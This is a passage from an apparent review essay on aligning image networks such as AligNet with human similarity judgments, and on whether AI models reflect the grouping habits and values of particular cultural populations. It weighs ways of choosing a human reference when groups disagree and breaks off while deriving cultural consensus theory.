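In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) went further and retrained whole networks with a method called AligNet. The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The figures here come from the version the team posted online, so the published ones may differ.

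The first step produces a "teacher", a network whose judgments stand in for those of people. The team started with SigLIP-So400m, which had learned to match pictures with text, and fitted a transform of its vectors, W, to the THINGS choices. They penalized how far W departed from scaling every feature equally, rather than the size of W as before. This change preserves more of what the network had already learned, especially about which pictures are very close to each other.

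The team also fitted the teacher to probabilities instead of single choices. Most THINGS triplets have only one answer, so they estimated the probabilities with VICE, a statistical model of all the choices together. After fitting, the teacher matched 61.7 per cent of human choices, up from 44.2 per cent.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these probabilities as human uncertainty. But when choices are pooled, a 60 to 40 split could also come from two groups that consistently disagree, and the teacher would learn it the same way.

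In the second step, the researchers used the teacher to judge photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images, about 690 for every photograph in the THINGS task. They sorted the images into clusters using the teacher's transformed vectors and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher then assigned a probability to each of the three possible pairs. This produced more than twice as many synthetic judgments as there are human judgments in THINGS.

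Finally, the team trained "student" networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet, the loss is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree. If the student had the original cow vectors and the teacher had the transformed ones, the loss for that triplet would be 0.32. Training could change all the student's weights, but another penalty discouraged large changes.

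The synthetic judgments saved money and also reduced overfitting. Students trained directly on the THINGS choices overfitted. They usually became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from one example than before training, and they even matched THINGS less well than students trained on the teacher's judgments.

### How much of the change came from people

The team also ran the whole procedure with a teacher that it had not fitted to human choices. This control shows how much of the improvement comes from the human judgments and how much from copying a strong network. The table gives the percentage of THINGS choices that each student matched:

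| Student and what it first learned from | Before | After copying the unfitted teacher | After copying the fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled images | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L, labelled images | 34.8 | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| DINOv1, images alone | 46.8 | 47.9 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2, images alone | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| CapPa, images and captions | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B, images and text | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

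For ViT-B, about half of the gain came from the teacher's original representation and half from the human judgments. For DINOv2, the unfitted teacher made the match slightly worse, so all of the gain came from the human judgments.

The aligned students also became more accurate at classifying images after seeing one example of each category, improving in 32 of 40 comparisons. But they got most of this benefit even when they copied a teacher that the team had not fitted to human judgments. Copying the fitted teacher worked better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small margin. The human judgments therefore changed which images the students treat as similar much more than they improved classification accuracy.

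Even a clear improvement on such tests wouldn't show that the new geometry suits everyone. The tests mostly measure how well a network names categories, such as whether it recognises poodles as dogs after training on Dalmatians. Moving things of the same kind closer together should help with that, whether or not most people would group them that way. A different geometry might work better on a test of finding things that people use together.

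The clearest change was that the model grouped pictures more strongly by kind. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and after training they were closer to other animals. On average, pictures from the same broad category moved closer together and further from pictures in other categories. The change was larger in the later layers. The team used the early layers for the BAPPS test of distorted image patches, where scores changed by less than 2 percentage points. The training therefore seems to have affected grouping far more than the comparison of fine visual detail.

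### Checking the students against new people

The researchers then chose 200 pairs of pictures that two versions of ViT-B scored differently for similarity, an aligned version trained by the fitted teacher and an unaligned version trained by the unfitted one. Both pictures in a pair came from the same ImageNet category. The aligned version scored half of the pairs as much more similar than the unaligned version did, and the reverse was true of the other half. The researchers recruited 49 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 5.

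People's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.641 with the aligned model's similarities and −0.122 with the unaligned model's. The negative correlation was not significantly different from zero. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned model treated as more alike.

This is good evidence that the human judgments affected how the model handles pictures the THINGS workers had never seen. But the instructions favoured the aligned model, because they told people to judge content and ignore superficial visual features. The strongest disagreements included pairs of red panda and golf cart pictures that seemed to differ in such features, for example with one in colour and the other in black and white. People free to choose their own criterion might have agreed with the unaligned model more often. Both pictures in a pair also always showed the same kind of thing,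 so the check couldn't show whether people would group a cow with a chicken or with grass.

For the Levels dataset, the team recruited 508 people through Prolific and kept 473. Participants had to be aged 18 to 50, be fluent in English and have an approval rating of at least 95 per cent. Their average age was about 32. The paper doesn't report which countries they or the 49 people in the other check lived in.

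Levels has three kinds of triplet, and the aligned students improved most on those with pictures from three broadly different categories. Before training, they matched the majority answer in 35 to 57 per cent of these triplets, and afterwards in 66 to 69 per cent. The later scores are above the reported human ceiling of 62 per cent, which is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four who saw the triplet. A model that reliably gives the popular answer can agree with the majority more often than a typical person does. Because the students had become very good at predicting the group's answer, they were poor at representing anyone who usually disagrees with it.

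### How a group's preference could reach the students

Suppose that most of the THINGS workers tend to match by kind and that another population more often matches by relationship. Fitting the teacher to the workers' choices would strengthen the features that distinguish kinds of thing. Because the transform applies to every vector, the teacher would apply the same emphasis to ImageNet. The students would then learn this emphasis from millions of examples and keep it after their engineers discarded the teacher.

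The way AligNet selects triplets could make the preference stronger. If the cow and the grass are in different clusters, any triplet that contains both must take its third picture from one of those clusters, so the third picture is always another animal or another plant. It is never something like a hammer, which would make the fact that cows eat grass the obvious connection. Triplets drawn completely at random would sometimes include such a combination. The researchers tried random triplets, but students trained on them were consistently worse at learning categories from one example. The more useful procedure may therefore also give students fewer chances to learn to group things by relationship.

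Some parts of this argument rest on experiments, while others are still inferences:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Human choices change how the teacher judges similarity | Demonstrated by the rise from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent |
| The students take over this change | Demonstrated by the comparison with the unfitted teacher |
| The change affects pictures that the THINGS workers never judged | Demonstrated with new judges and ImageNet pictures |
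| Some of the change reflects a preference that other populations lack | Inferred from studies of people |
| Selecting triplets by cluster strengthens a preference for kind | Inferred from the procedure |
| Another population would disagree with the students more because of the training | Inferred; the team did not test this |

The inference about other populations is plausible but far from certain. The triad studies found a modest gap between Americans and Chinese people and used a different task, and the THINGS workers didn't judge by kind alone. We can't tell from this how strongly the teacher learned to prefer kind, or whether people elsewhere would lack that preference.

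### Why people from the same pool can't reveal it

If the people who test a model share a habit with those who trained it, the model scores well for having learned that habit. Suppose that on some contested triplets, 70 per cent of workers match by kind and 30 per cent by relationship. A model that always matches by kind scores 70 per cent on these triplets when tested against a new sample from the same pool of workers. It would score only 30 per cent in a population with the opposite preference, but the test includes nobody from that population.

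Researchers can test whether the transform works for new objects by leaving some THINGS photographs out of the fitting, but the answers still come from the same pool of workers. The Levels participants and the 49 raters came from a different platform, so tests against their answers are more independent. But both groups took part online, the paper doesn't report their countries, and the Levels participants all had to be fluent in English. A high score on these tests shows that the model's judgments extend beyond the THINGS workers, but not that they hold across cultures.

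Even a test in the right population could miss the problem if researchers looked only at the overall score. If contested triplets make up a tenth of the test and the model scores 65 per cent on the rest, it would score 65.5 per cent overall with the first group and 61.5 per cent with the second. A researcher could easily blame a four-point drop on careless answers or unfamiliar photographs. To find the cause, they would have to report the score on contested triplets separately.

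### Different networks move towards one geometry

Fitting several networks to the same judgments makes them more alike. In the table of student scores, the gap between the best and worst network shrinks from about 16 points before training to 2 points afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the networks' internal similarities became much more alike, even though the networks had originally learned from different data in different ways.

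Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied the same effect in 20 networks. They fitted a linear transform of each network to 4.5 million THINGS choices and compared the distances between all 1,854 photographs before and after the transform. Every network moved towards the geometry of VICE, which earlier researchers had fitted directly to the same choices, as we would expect when all the networks have to reproduce the same answers. The networks that started furthest from VICE also changed a great deal.

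Avitan and Golan tested whether the original networks could still be told apart. They used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, about as inconsistent as real ones, then fitted all 20 original networks to those answers from scratch. With a few thousand answers, the network that had generated them predicted them best less than 20 per cent of the time. Even with 4.2 million, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 5 per cent, so the networks had not become identical, but they were often hard to tell apart.

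A high score after fitting is therefore weak evidence that a network originally represented things as people do. Agreement between several aligned models also doesn't independently confirm an answer. If an engineer uses three of them as automatic raters and all three prefer the chicken to the grass, the engineer may be counting the preference of one pool of workers three times.

Other researchers' models can also acquire that preference without using any THINGS data, because the AligNet team released its trained networks. Born and colleagues started from these networks in their work on context. They added a component that changes the similarities between three pictures according to a fourth, which improved odd-one-out accuracy for both the original and the aligned networks. With this component, the aligned networks reached very similar accuracy to one another on a separate set of human judgments.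 The result shows that later training can still adjust an aligned network, so a preference learned from the THINGS workers need not be permanent.

### Shared categories and earlier training data

The most natural reply to this concern is that most of what the networks learn from people is common to everyone. AligNet training moved living things closer together in the networks' representations and further from non-living things, and the four language groups compared in Minnesota all made a similar distinction. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test whether different cultures share the distinctions their networks learned, but it is hard to imagine a population that would prefer the original network's placement of lizards near fruit.

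This reply probably covers most of the change. It is weaker for triplets with two sensible answers, such as the cow, the chicken and the grass, where people know the same facts and differ only in how much weight they give them. The transform adjusts weights of this kind, so a population could share all of the teacher's categories and still object to how much they count.

The choice of objects may also affect what the students learn. AligNet training improved the match with human similarity ratings within the categories of animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS has more objects related to animals and cars. If they are right, the list of American English nouns used to build THINGS partly determines the categories in which a network becomes more human-like.

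A second reply is that the original networks were never neutral. SigLIP learned from pictures and their accompanying text, and ViT-B learned from ImageNet's category labels, so both could have picked up the habits of the people who wrote the text or designed the categories. Some of the match with human judgments certainly comes from this earlier training. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, without fitting it to the THINGS choices. It matched the majority in 61.3 per cent of the Levels triplets with broadly different categories, almost exactly the human figure. Training ViT-B to copy the unfitted teacher had also raised its THINGS score by more than 12 points.

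So a model without alignment training would still have group-specific habits, and a habit found in an aligned model might not come from the THINGS workers. But the comparison with an unfitted teacher can separate the two sources. We would suspect the earlier training data if both versions of a student preferred the chicken to the grass equally often, and the workers if only the aligned version did.

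Researchers could test the whole chain by fitting one teacher to each of two groups' answers and using each teacher to train a separate copy of the same student. The THINGS data might already allow this for age, because they include the ages of more than half of the workers. If new participants in each age group agreed more with the student trained on their own group's answers, a difference between the groups would have carried through every step. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the two age groups may not differ enough. To test for culture, researchers would need to collect new judgments and record each participant's country and language.

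## Models compared with more than one human population

Most researchers who compare an AI model with several populations study language models, because these can take a psychologist's questionnaire almost unchanged. Some questions are about which things belong together, and others are about values, such as whether most people can be trusted. Results about values are weak evidence about similarity judgments, because a model whose answers on religion and politics resemble those of Swedes may not group a cow, a chicken and some grass as Swedes do.

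### A GPT model and 31 populations

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected in *Which Humans?* to the common claim that language models respond like "humans". They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models 20 triads of words, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and asked which two were most closely related. Pairing hair with beard is a taxonomic match, and pairing hair with shampoo is a thematic one. The researchers queried the model 1,100 times and compared its average with those of 31 human populations. The model's average was closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

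People in 30 of the populations took the test on the website yourmorals.org. Researchers interviewed the remaining population, the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, in person with a similar version. Visitors to a psychology website may well differ from other people in their country, so the ranking of countries is less certain than one might expect from the number of countries.

Comparing averages also hides differences on individual triads. If a model made thematic matches in the first 10 triads and taxonomic matches in the other 10, and a population did the opposite, both would score 50 per cent while disagreeing on every triad. Carstensen's American and Italian participants largely agreed on which triads suited a thematic match, so a model could easily match a population's average without matching its pattern across triads. Comparing the answers to each triad would reveal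 the mismatch.

Atari and colleagues also gave the model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust and politics. Their human data came from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They scored how closely the model resembled each nation by correlating its answers with that nation's average answers. For 49 of the nations, they could compare these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so the model tended to resemble people less the further their culture was from that of the US.

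In their abstract, the researchers attribute the −0.70 correlation to "cognitive psychological tasks", but it comes from the values survey. They calculated no such correlation for the triads, so the figure doesn't measure how far a model's way of grouping things departs from that of other cultures. The model was closest to the United States, but it wasn't a typical American, because it was an outlier among the human populations on two of the main dimensions along which the survey answers varied.

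### The same model prompted in English and Chinese

Ji's bilingual students from Beijing made more relational pairs in Chinese than in English, and several teams have looked for a similar change in language models. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared GPT's answers to the same measures in Chinese and English, and then tested ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers led the study, both models gave more independent and analytic answers in English and more interdependent and holistic ones in Chinese.

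The models chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented how closely the self is connected with others. They also read short stories and rated how far personality or the situation had caused people's behaviour. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports that, when prompted in Chinese, the models chose circles with more overlap and attributed more of the behaviour to the situation. The other measures of cognitive style concerned logical arguments and expectations of change. The models never had to judge which things are alike, so the results don't show that they group objects differently in the two languages.

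Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that even these differences depend on the models and questions used. Lu's team had used only 4 to 12 items per task. Sun and Wang tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, on four main experiments with 30 to 60 items each. They found no overall effect of prompt language in any of the four.

This is a serious challenge, but not an exact replication. Lu's team had not released its items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they also required the models to justify every answer. In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could remove the very difference they were looking for. (The journal that published the original study declined to publish their criticism, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge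 the conclusions.)

Across the four experiments, Sun and Wang do report significant effects of language in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, when chance alone would produce one or two. Two of these were in GPT and one was in ERNIE. In an additional task with pictures like Lu's, only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages. It seems that changing the language can change a model's answers, but not reliably enough to predict how a new model will answer new questions.

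Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, come closer to similarity judgments, because they included triads such as seagull, sky and dog. They prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ERNIE 4.5 in both languages, running each combination 100 times. As in Ji's study, the score is relational pairs minus categorical ones:

| Model | Prompted in Chinese | Prompted in English |
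|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average of the two | 7.10 | 7.04 |

GPT-4o, the American model, matched by relationship more than ERNIE, the Chinese model, which reverses the usual difference between Americans and Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese moved GPT-4o towards relational pairs, as it had moved the Beijing students, but it moved ERNIE away from them. These two effects almost exactly cancel, so averaging across the models would hide the effect of language.

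All four scores are positive, so both models preferred relational pairs in both languages. This fits poorly with the 2023 result, in which a GPT model resembled people from some of the countries where researchers expect the most categorical answers. The newer model, the choice of triads or the wording of the question could each explain the change. But it no longer seems justified to claim in general that GPT groups things the way Westerners do.

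Hu and colleagues conclude that neither the developer's country nor the prompt language gives a model a recognisable human culture, and they propose that models have a "machine culture" of their own. The first claim seems right for these two models, but with only one model from each country, we can't separate the effect of the country from the other differences between GPT-4o and ERNIE. The 100 runs don't help, since they are repeated samples from one program, not answers from 100 people. More runs would make the averages more precise, but only more triads and more models could show whether the pattern is general.

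### Colours and scenes

Colour is more directly linked to perception. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported that GPT-4 reproduced differences between English and Russian speakers in how they name colours. A model could learn from Russian text which shades each of the two Russian words for blue covers, so the result is good evidence that a language model can acquire a group's colour vocabulary, but not good evidence that it represents the blues as looking more different in Russian.

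Hu's team also asked GPT-4o and ERNIE to describe complex scenes in detail. ERNIE named 12.3 objects on average and GPT-4o 8.7, a gap that resembles the difference in attention to background that researchers have reported between East Asians and Americans. The effect of language doesn't fit that pattern, because ERNIE named more objects in English (13.1) than in Chinese (11.6), and language made little difference to GPT-4o.

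The measure is also a poor test of attention to context. Hu and colleagues counted all the objects in a description, not just those in the background, so a model could score higher by writing more. The result reversed when they had image generators draw landscapes. The American generator, DALL-E 3, included more objects than the Chinese one, iRAG-1.0 (11.5 against 8.1). We can therefore infer little about "Chinese models" from either task alone. The reversal doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent, because the generators are different programs from the ones that described the scenes.

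Hu and colleagues took the expected human differences from earlier studies instead of testing new participants. This is a further weakness because Frank's team could not reproduce many of the expected differences between Americans and Chinese people. If people in two countries don't reliably differ on a task, a model that doesn't show the expected difference may match current human behaviour better than the benchmark does.

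Studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have used images and answers from more than one culture. Amith Ananthram and colleagues found in 2024 that such models did better with Western than with East Asian material. Prompting in Chinese reduced the gap, but it helped much more when the model's text training had included plenty of Chinese. So part of a model's bias in describing pictures can come from the text it was trained on before it processed any pictures.

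In 2023, Andre Ye and colleagues found that captions in several languages, taken together, mentioned a wider range of objects, relationships and properties than the same number of captions in one language. Models trained on captions in a given language also did best on captions in that language. But a caption records what someone chose to mention, so these differences could come from people who see the same things but habitually describe them differently.

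### Which pictures people remember in China and North America

Chen, Wang and Woodman (2025), in *What is memorable across the Pacific Ocean shows evidence of prior learning*, used a neural network to study a difference between two groups of people. They tested 120 people in China with 600 pictures of everyday objects and compared them with 120 people in the United States and Canada whom another team had tested with the same pictures. Each person studied 150 pictures for one second each, then saw them mixed with 150 new ones and rated, from 1 to 6, how sure they were that they had seen each picture before.

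A picture's memorability score is its average rating from people who had studied it minus its average rating from people who hadn't. If people who had studied a picture of a hammer gave it 5.2 on average and the others gave it 1.9, its score would be 3.3. Subtracting the second rating corrects for the fact that some pictures feel familiar even to people who have never seen them.

The two groups' scores correlated at 0.69, so the groups agreed substantially about which pictures are easy to remember. The gap between 0.69 and 1 is not a measure of culture, because about 30 people in each group studied any one picture and every score therefore contains some chance variation. If comparing random halves of each group gave a reliability of 0.7, even two groups with identical memories would show a correlation of about 0.7. If the reliability were 0.9, the true correlation between the groups would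 be about 0.77. Chen and colleagues don't report the reliability, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is real.

To find out what kinds of object each group remembered better, the researchers used the 49 dimensions that Zheng and colleagues had derived from the early odd-one-out data. The 600 pictures had no scores on these dimensions, so the researchers estimated them. They passed the original THINGS photographs through CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, fitted a statistical model that predicted each dimension from CLIP's output, and applied that model to the new pictures. On the THINGS photographs, the predicted and real scores correlated above 0.8 for 33 of the 49 dimensions.

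The researchers compared 71 objects that were above the middle of the range only for the North Americans with 72 that were above it only for the Chinese. The North American set scored higher on five dimensions, including those for tools, metal things and musical things. The Chinese set scored higher on eight, including those for plants, animals, clothing and faces. If the researchers chose the direction of each one-tailed test after seeing the data, about five of the 49 comparisons would have been significant by chance, so some of the 13 differences are probably accidental.

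A further analysis looked only at the part of each group's scores that the other group's scores didn't predict. Here are the shares of the variation in that part that different dimensions explained:

| Dimensions used | Specific to the Chinese group | Specific to the North American group |
|---|---|---|
| Six related to living things or the body | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| Six unrelated to them | 12.1% | 6.0% |

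Chen and colleagues suggest that people better remember objects that are familiar from their surroundings. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how often participants had seen a hammer or a plant, and young adults in Chinese cities may not see more plants than Americans do.

The study shows that when one group serves as the human reference, dimensions derived from its judgments can help describe another group. The workers who supplied the THINGS choices were separate from the Chinese participants, yet the dimensions captured some of what distinguished the pictures those participants remembered. That is more than we would expect if the dimensions described only the workers' own habits.

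A Chinese sample might still have produced different dimensions. The researchers could detect differences only on the 49 dimensions they started with. If the Chinese participants remembered some objects better because they associated them with a festival or a school subject, and no dimension represented that association, its effect would have been part of the unexplained variation. Most of the variation specific to each group remained unexplained, though much of it may be chance. The study also measured memory, and two groups could remember different pictures but still agree about which ones are alike.

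### Chinese-developed models on values surveys

Values surveys provide most of the evidence on whether a model's origin affects which populations it resembles. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD countries, and those of BLOOM, which was designed for many languages, were the least close. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was in between. A model's training or origin therefore seemed to affect how closely it resembled WEIRD populations.

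Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, reached a different conclusion with twelve models, including three versions of Qwen and another Chinese-developed model, Yi. They used ten survey questions to place the models on a map of 88 countries. One axis of the map runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused to answer some questions and had no position. These are the average positions of the other ten:

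| Model | Developer's location | Self-expression | Secular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
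| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are on the self-expressive side, where Western countries tend to be. The four Chinese-developed models average 2.80 on that axis and the other six 3.09, so the developer's location made little difference. But the two smaller Qwen models scored so high on secular values that they fell outside the plotted range, and describing them as close to any Western country would be misleading.

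The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Qwen can be less Western than GPT-3.5 and still be on the Western side of the map. The studies also tested different versions of Qwen with different questions. Zhou's team used one fixed wording, so we don't know how much a small change in wording would have shifted its models' positions. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so we also don't know whether prompting in Chinese would have shifted the positions of Qwen and Yi.

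These findings don't show whose similarity judgments Qwen or Yi would match. The models' answers about abortion or national pride could reflect later training in how to talk to users, which may not have changed how they represent cows and grass. A designer who switches to a model from another country won't necessarily get a better match with that country's people.

### When the wording matters more than the country

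Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much a model's answers to a question vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They repeated the question with different random settings, reworded the instructions in 30 ways, and calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread from random settings + spread from rewording) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the model's own variation exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question (42 per cent). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.41 units on the map, about eight times the average difference between the Chinese-developed models and the others on the self-expression axis.

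The ratio divides the variation in a model's answers by the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 points and the models differ from one another by 0.4. The ratio is 1.25, which fails the test. But if countries differed by 2 points on the same question, we could still tell which countries the models resembled. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank the models against each other, but a weaker reason to doubt that they share a general leaning.

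Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the format without changing what the questions meant, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four possible answers, a model could shift that far by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

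In another experiment, the models compared job application letters written in different cultural styles. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed the results considerably for some styles. Sun and Wang asked for justifications, which could partly explain why the two teams reached different results about prompt language.

Models also failed to imitate a country's people reliably. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries would, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt tuned on examples of human answers reduced the ratio to about two. So for these questions, answers from people in another country were usually closer to a population's answers than those from a model told to imitate it.

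A test's answer format can produce its result, most clearly in tests of whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose between them, but when it could answer that it had no preference, it did so every time. Triads and odd-one-out trials also force a choice, and the Japanese four-year-olds in Imai and Mazuka's follow-up often picked both matches when they were allowed to. A model or a child may therefore appear to have a cultural preference only because the task didn't let them accept both options.

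Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such evaluations are worthless. Their criticism applies less to the image networks that engineers align with human judgments, because researchers calculate those networks' similarities from vectors and have no question to reword. Comparing an image network with two populations should therefore be easier than comparing a chatbot with them, provided that both populations judge the same pictures under the same instructions. None of these studies compared an image network with two populations in this way, or trained one on the similarity judgments of two cultures.

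## Ways of choosing a reference when people disagree

A designer who collects similarity judgments from several populations has at least five options when the answers conflict. The designer can pool all the answers, take a balanced sample of the populations, fit a separate model to each group or person, align the model only on structure that all the groups share, or keep the current human reference and state which population it came from.

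To compare the options, suppose judges from two groups see a cow, a chicken and some grass and pick the odd one out. In group A, 80 per cent pick the grass and 20 per cent the chicken. In group B, 30 per cent pick the grass and 70 per cent the chicken. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the judges. A model's score is the percentage of judges whose answer it matches.

| Option | Model's odd one out | Score in A | Score in B | Score in the 90 to 10 mix |
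|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everyone | Grass | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Sample both groups equally | Grass | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Maximize the worse-off group's score | Grass and chicken, half the time each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fit a model to each group | Grass for A, chicken for B | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Align only on shared structure | Depends on the original network | – | – | – |
| Keep the reference and name its population | Grass | 80% | 30% | 75% |

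### Pooling and balanced sampling

Pooling takes the least work, and no single answer could score higher than 75 per cent in this mix. Where the groups answer alike, pooling also reduces chance error, because each triplet gets more answers. The drawback here is that the score for group B is only 30 per cent, which the overall score hides, as in the earlier example of the parrot and the chick.

Recruiting equal numbers from each group doesn't change the best single answer in this case. In a balanced sample, 55 per cent of people pick the grass, so grass is still the best answer, and it still matches the choice of 30 per cent of group B. Chicken would become the best answer only if group B supplied more than 60 per cent of the judgments.

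Balance matters more when a model learns probabilities, as AligNet's teacher did. The 90 to 10 mix teaches the model that 75 per cent of people pick the grass, while a balanced sample teaches it 55 per cent. Measured by the loss that AligNet's students minimized, balancing the sample reduces the mismatch with group B from 0.45 to 0.13 but raises the mismatch with group A from 0.01 to 0.14. The balanced model predicts a nearly even split, which is about equally wrong for both groups.

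A balanced sample also makes it easier to detect disagreement between the groups. If 1,000 people answer and only 100 are from group B, the margin of error on that group's 30 per cent is about 9 points. With 500 from group B, it is about 4 points. This is probably the best reason to pay for the extra recruitment and translation, even if the designer later weights the answers differently.

It isn't obvious which populations should count equally, though. Weighting every country equally would give each Icelander thousands of times as much influence as each Indian, and weighting every language equally would produce yet another reference.

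A designer who cares most about the worse-off group can aim to make the lower of the two scores as high as possible. If the model picks the grass with probability p, its scores are:

score in A = 20 + 60p

score in B = 70 − 40p

The two groups' scores are equal, at 50 per cent, when p is 0.5. Compared with always choosing grass, group B gains 20 points, group A loses 30, and the overall score falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The model also has to answer at random, so a photo library might put the cow with the chicken one day and with the grass the next. If the model must always give the same answer, the rule selects grass, because the lower of the two groups' scores is 30 per cent with grass and 20 per cent with chicken.

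Equal scores also require unequal sacrifices, since the best possible scores are 80 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B. Picking the grass 60 per cent of the time would put each group 24 points below its best, at 56 and 46 per cent. Which rule is fairer depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people who get it, which these figures don't measure.

### A model for each group

Separate models for the two groups score 80 and 70 per cent, the best possible when only a person's group is known. Under the choice rule for odd-one-out trials, the cow's similarity to the chicken must be 1.39 higher than its similarity to the grass to produce group A's answers, and 0.85 lower to produce group B's. The models needn't be completely separate, because one network could supply the same features for both groups and give more weight to "animal" for A and to "pasture" for B.

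The gain from separate models is smaller than the scores suggest. Out of 1,000 people in the 90 to 10 mix, 250 pick the chicken, and the pooled model gets them all wrong. Separate models don't help the 180 of them who are in group A. Group B's model matches the 70 people in that group who pick the chicken but not the 30 who pick the grass, whom the pooled model matched, so a net of only 40 more people in 1,000 get the answer they would have given.

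Real groups can be at least as mixed. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examines native Arabic annotators' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how culturally appropriate a language model's responses were. In each of the 50 cases with the most disagreement, at least one annotator gave a 1 and another gave a 5. One prompt asked for a story about a woman who splits her inheritance equally with her infant brother, and the response received 1, 1 and 5. The average, 2.3, matches none of the annotators' ratings. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur, but in every one of them, a single rating from a model of "Arab judgment" would have differed from at least one annotator's.

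A group model can also stereotype people by making them seem more unanimous than they are. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten language models answer World Values Survey questions for ten countries, using six prompts for each model. They compared agreement among the models' answers with agreement among real respondents. On religious values in the five more ethnically diverse countries, the models' typical answer matched the typical human answer on every question. But the main shared pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in the human answers.

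The models agreed too much in 18 of the 24 combinations of topic and type of country, but on happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, they agreed with one another much less than people did. The comparison is rough, because ten programs answering six prompts are not a sample of a country's people, but it shows that a model can give a country's typical answer and still misrepresent how much people there differ.

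One response is to simulate several people from each country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that uses four invented personas per country and accounts for their disagreements. But with one of the language models tested, the four personas disagreed on an average of only 8.9 per cent of 310 scenarios, and any two of them agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Two random members of group A would agree only 68 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but personas that nearly always agree can't represent much dissent.

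Fitting a model to each person avoids guessing someone's judgments from their nationality. In the example, such a model could approach 100 per cent accuracy if everyone has a fixed preference, but could do no better than the group model if everyone wavers. The gain Higashi found on odd-one-out trials also held for faces the person had never judged, where accuracy rose from 57.4 to 62.9 per cent. However, every user has to answer some questions first, and the system has to store something about how they judge.

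### Cultural consensus theory

Before pooling answers, a designer can test whether people are working from a common set of answers. Anthropologists do this with cultural consensus theory, described in *Culture as Consensus: A Theory of Culture and Informant Accuracy* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986). The method uses how often people agree to estimate the correct answers in a culture and which people know them, since a fieldworker often knows neither.

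The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Person i knows an answer with probability D_i, called their competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people give the same answer with probability:

P(same answer) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

Rearranging this gives the product of their competences:

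D_i D_j = (L × P(same answer) − 1) / (L − 1)

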